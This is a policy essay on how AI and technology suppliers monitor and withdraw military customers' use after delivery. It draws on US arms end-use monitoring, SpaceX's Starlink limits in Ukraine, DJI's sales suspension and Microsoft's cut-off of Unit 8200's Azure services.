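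The greatest weakness of limits in a model's contract is that an integrator can replace the model. The new supplier may have agreed to no limits, and the user may barely notice the change. The limit therefore belongs in the baseline of the whole system as well as in the model's contract. "Claude may not select targets" did not survive a change of supplier, so the baseline needs a rule that covers any model, such as "Maven may not use any language model to select targets without approval."

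### Models that need no contract

In June 2024 researchers, some of them at Chinese army institutes, described ChatBIT, a tool they had built on an early Llama model to gather and process military intelligence. Reuters reported on the work that November. Meta said any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy. But the researchers already had the model on their own computers, and Meta had no practical way to take it back.

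A friendly army can do the same more openly. It can download an open-weight model and run it on a closed network without telling the developer, and a licence that allows military use may require nothing in return. The June memorandum encourages agencies to adapt open-source AI, partly to avoid depending on a single supplier. This serves the aim of keeping companies from interfering in operations, but it also removes an outsider who might have asked what the model was now doing.

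Every part of the clause then has to become an internal army rule. The army's baseline would define the use, its own official would receive the notice, and its inspector would read logs that the army must decide to keep. Such a rule can be as strict as any contract, and it applies to every model the army uses. But the army can waive it without anyone outside noticing, unless a law requires it to report the waiver.

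## Watching use after delivery and withdrawing access

A clause that requires notice of a new use works only if the user gives notice or someone else notices the change. The army with the border tower may forget, or choose not, to tell its supplier that it now picks targets from the tower's logs. Owners and suppliers therefore need ways to monitor a system in use, mainly logs, audits, incident reports and approvals that expire. A supplier that still controls part of the system can also switch it off.

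### Ways to keep watch

A log can reveal a change of role only if it records where each output went. Suppose the tower's software sends its vehicle labels to the screen at the post for two years and then starts sending them to a mortar battery. The labels look the same, so only the address reveals the change. Whoever runs the computers has to keep the log and let an inspector read it. Even a complete log would not show a soldier reading a position off the screen and phoning it to the battery, much as the controllers in Vicenza tried to guide pilots by radio before the Predator had a laser.

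An auditor could find out about the phone call by interviewing soldiers and comparing the tower's records with the battery's fire orders. The auditor would need access to people and places, which the user can refuse and war can make dangerous. Auditors may also end up checking whatever is easiest to count.

Incident reports record things that went wrong, such as a patrol stopping the wrong car, so they miss new uses that work well. They also depend on people admitting mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but its entry on Microsoft's work for Israel, *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), draws on news articles that Microsoft could already read. An official repository like the one proposed in the Senate could add cases that never reach the press.

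Since 2023, the US State Department has had a procedure for handling reports that a foreign force harmed civilians with American weapons. According to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, officials first establish whether the force used an American weapon. They then consider what that means for policy, including whether the country broke its agreement, and decide how to respond. An army could follow the same steps, checking in the first whether the system was doing the job set out in its baseline.

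An expiry date makes the user come back, describe the current use and ask for more time, though it detects nothing by itself. It works only if an official is willing to let an approval lapse, which gets harder once a unit depends on the system. After a few renewals, the request may become a formality. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes emergency help the company gave the Israeli government after October 7, 2023, to rescue hostages. Microsoft limited the time and the services, and refused some requests. It gave neither the end date nor an example of a refusal, so outsiders can't judge how firm the limits were.

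When an approval expires, only the added function, such as the tower's emergency link to the gun, should stop, and the system should continue in its baseline role.

### How the United States checks on exported weapons

American end-use monitoring is the largest test of watching equipment after delivery. Countries that receive US weapons through government sales or aid promise to use them only for agreed purposes, keep them secure and not pass them on. Pentagon staff at US embassies check at least one item each quarter in the course of other work. Every year they also inspect the storage sites for sensitive items, such as night-vision devices and some missiles, and count the stock by serial number. One official told GAO that he always looked for broken seals on missile containers.

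These checks can reveal theft and tampering, but GAO found in 2022 that the monitoring was not designed to detect use for an unauthorised purpose. A drone in the right hangar with the right serial number passes inspection regardless of how it has been used. This is the most serious gap for tracing drift from support to offensive use. By September 2024, the Pentagon was still working with the State Department on a study of the problem.

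Checking whether a system is being used for its agreed purpose also requires an agreement that clearly defines that purpose. In one case, Pentagon officials reported that a country might be misusing an aircraft. The State Department decided that the country had not broken the agreement, because the agreement had never clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. The department then told the embassy to clarify those limits.

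By February 2025, the Pentagon had listed 158 possible violations. Officials had learned of 12 from news or social media and 15 from the recipients. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 but could not show that it had assessed whether most of the others needed reporting. It had received 23 of the 53 open cases more than three years earlier. One concerned an American military vehicle that had allegedly gone to a terrorist group, and the official responsible could not remember it.

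Many entries may be minor, so the total is a poor measure of how many weapons countries misused. The U.S. handling of cases is more worrying, since GAO examined 12 closely and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries concerned while investigations were open. The embassy staff who do the monitoring also manage the sales programs, and a Pentagon official said these staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of upsetting relations. Still, after one confirmed transfer violation, the State Department paused security aid and moved millions of dollars elsewhere.

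War makes it harder to keep track of delivered weapons. A December 2025 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the American weapons in Israel that were subject to stricter checks, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza (Noury, 2025). The auditors blamed staff shortages and conditions in Israel. The weapons without records weren't necessarily missing, but nobody could have shown where they were. In Ukraine, where early audits had also found serious gaps, checks improved markedly after the United States added staff (The Intercept, 2025). War is therefore a poor excuse for permanently weak monitoring, though since 2022 the Pentagon has let countries in hostile conditions count some of their own stock and report the result.

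Private companies' arms exports fall under a separate State Department program, Blue Lantern, which mainly checks whether foreign buyers are genuine. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that a little under a third of the cases Blue Lantern closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable. These checks help catch front companies, but a genuine buyer can still change how it uses the goods.

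### Starlink over Ukraine

SpaceX began sending terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, to Ukraine shortly after Russia invaded in February 2022. On February 8, 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that Ukrainians had used the service in ways that were "unintentional and not part of any agreement" (Breaking Defense, 2023). NTD quotes her as saying "We know the military is using them for comms, and that's ok", but she said SpaceX had never intended offensive use.

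Shotwell then told reporters that SpaceX could limit the use of Starlink with drones and had already done so. *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* (Roulette, 2023) reports that the aim was to stop the Ukrainian military from controlling drones through the service. Ordinary communications stayed on. According to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha, Shotwell declined to say what the company had done, so the public does not know which drones lost their links, where, or when.

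SpaceX imposed limits within a year of sending the first terminals. Shotwell referred to reports of drone control when she explained them. Because the company runs the network, it may also have seen the new use in its own data, but she didn't say so. Ukraine could not change supplier because it had "no viable alternative" (Fortune, 2023).

Shotwell's distinction between communications and attack is hard to apply. Fortune reported that Ukrainian forces also used Starlink to locate the enemy and direct artillery. A message giving a battery the coordinates of a Russian gun counts as communications, but it also makes Starlink part of the kill chain. A limit on drone control could also stop an unarmed drone that warns a platoon of an attack.

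Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) found that the company's explanation conflicted with its work for the US Army, which had used Starlink in experiments meant to speed up firing at targets. The criticism is fair if Shotwell meant that Starlink should not be used in any attack. But she may have meant only that Ukraine's contract didn't cover attacks, which could be consistent with the Army work because each customer can have different terms. According to Mezha, she described Ukraine's contract as humanitarian.

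### DJI stops selling

In March 2022 the Ukrainian government asked the Chinese company DJI to ground any of its drones that Russia's military was using. In April DJI said it was "unequivocally opposed" to fitting munitions to its drones and had refused to customise them for military use, according to ZDNet's *DJI temporarily suspends operations in Russia and Ukraine*. About a week later, on April 26, DJI (2022) announced that it would temporarily suspend all business in Russia and Ukraine.

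DJI gave two reasons for temporarily stopping business in Russia and Ukraine. A spokesperson told Caixin that the company was checking its compliance with laws including China's export controls (*Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine*, 2022). DJI also cited principle, saying in a statement that it "abhors any use of our drones to cause harm" (Gordon, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*, 2022).

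The company learned of the military use from public reports and Kyiv's appeal, if not earlier. It stopped sales two months after the full-scale invasion began, but its announcement did not mention disabling drones that people already owned. Soldiers on both sides kept flying them, and Ukrainian crews armed them. Neither army needed another manufacturer, because both already had the aircraft and volunteers could buy more in third countries.

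The suspension kept DJI from selling directly into the war, which may have been what its lawyers wanted. But it came too late to serve as a check on arming drones, because DJI no longer had any part in what crews attached to the drones they owned.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft worked closely with Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, for years and says it did not know what the unit was doing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the head of the unit in November 2021. By early 2022 engineers from both organisations were designing a separate area for the unit in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an investigation with the Guardian and Local Call. The unit used it to store recordings of phone calls by millions of Palestinians. Its own servers had only had room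 for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects.

A store of recordings is at step 1, observe, but three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used this store to plan airstrikes in Gaza. When planning a strike on someone in a crowded area, officers would examine calls by people nearby, according to Guardian reporting summarised in CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. Other sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

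Microsoft's first review followed press reports and complaints from employees. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Fortune noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm it had hired or release that firm's report.

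The Guardian and its partners published their story about the phone calls on August 6. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers never opened the ministry's files. They relied on Microsoft's business records and found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

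At least some of those records presumably existed in May. The first reviewers asked broadly whether Microsoft's products had harmed anyone, while the second had a specific allegation about a unit, a kind of data and two countries. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. A supplier that can't read a customer's files can still watch for unusual amounts of storage, if someone has decided in advance what counts as unusual.

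Some Microsoft employees in Israel may have known more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the company's local executives were not supposed to hear exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft denied knowing about the surveillance. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft feared some staff in Israel had not been fully open, and that the inquiry examined their conflicting loyalties. Several had served in Unit 8200 or were still reservists. Microsoft has since promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles foreign security clearances, and periodic reviews when a sensitive project changes. Employees can now report concerns anonymously.

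The cut-off came about three and a half years after the work began, and the customer was ready for it. The recordings appeared to leave the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered questions about this. According to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that "there is no damage" to operations. They had reason to play down any effect, but nobody has published evidence of one. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) said most of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was still in place.

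### What the provider of an AI model can see

A company that runs a language model on its own computers is in a position like SpaceX's, because each use passes through its service. The publisher of an open-weight model, like DJI, can withhold only its next product. In arrangements between these two, the developer's control over use depends on who operates the computers and what the contracts allow.

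| Where the model runs | What the provider can see | What it can switch off | Who is better placed to notice a new role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own service | Accounts and amount of use; requests and answers if its privacy terms allow | An account, a function or a type of request | The customer's auditors, who can see what users did with an answer |
| Another company's cloud | Perhaps only billing totals, unless the contract gives it more | Future versions; current access only with the cloud company's help | The cloud company, or the integrator that built the tool |
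| A classified network | Nothing by default; more if its own cleared staff or filters are part of the arrangement | Usually nothing already installed | A government inspector with clearance |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing; it can only withhold later versions | The user's own auditors, or a reporter with sources inside |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks. Microsoft ran Azure itself and still missed the change, partly because it had promised not to look at customers' content. A model provider could keep a similar promise and have software sort the requests. Nobody would read them, but an official could still learn that requests to rank people had risen from none to 400 a week.

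Microsoft said in May 2025 that its review did not cover software on customers' own servers or the Israeli government's work on other companies' clouds. A provider that reports finding "no evidence" should therefore list the places where it looked. If customers can reach a model by all four routes, a clean report on the provider's own service might cover only a small share of the model's use.

The provider should also be able to receive information from outside. In all three cases, the public account of how the supplier learned of the new use involves press reports or a government's appeal. A reporting address for soldiers, integrators' employees and journalists would cost little, but someone would have to answer the reports.

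### The cost of switching off

Cutting off service is most effective when the customer has no alternative, which is also when it does the most harm. Unit 8200 had a backup and a plan to move. A Ukrainian crew that lost its Starlink connection could lose its drone, and the troops relying on that drone would lose their view of the enemy. Because SpaceX didn't say what it had limited, other crews couldn't tell whether their own service would be limited next.

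It is also uncomfortable for a company to decide such things in a war. Shotwell wasn't elected, and she was restricting a country under invasion. DJI avoided taking sides, but only by treating the invaded country the same as the invader. The D.C. Circuit has even treated a supplier's influence over its model as a security risk in itself.

Berger makes the best case for letting companies keep the power to withdraw access. He doubts that any public body would reliably have restrained Unit 8200's surveillance, because the unit was under pressure to collect more after October 7 and courts in many democracies defer to their governments on security. But he also asks whether a company that objects to surveillance on its cloud must worry about Word and Excel too, and warns that security agencies may stop relying on private firms. Israel's justice ministry had already warned in 2022 that foreign lawsuits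 could lead to orders restricting cloud services.

Much of the harm from withdrawing access comes from surprise, which a contract can reduce. The contract can let the supplier withdraw one function while the rest keep running, require warning unless continuing the service would be illegal, and name the official who may extend the service while people find a replacement. A contract for Starlink could have set published limits on armed drones without restricting reconnaissance and medical traffic, although SpaceX might have struggled to tell armed drones from reconnaissance drones. Whoever pays for the service has the best chance of getting such terms. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, assumes that the US government had agreed to cover at least part of Starlink's cost in Ukraine by the time SpaceX announced its limits.

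An official who can extend the service is little help when the official's own government is behind the misuse. Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions by American companies. That would involve an elected government, but the same government may be arming the customer. Its officials approved billions of dollars in new sales while still investigating the buyers. A supplier with good evidence that its service is helping to commit a crime should therefore keep the right to stop providing it, even if the customer can move to a competitor within days.
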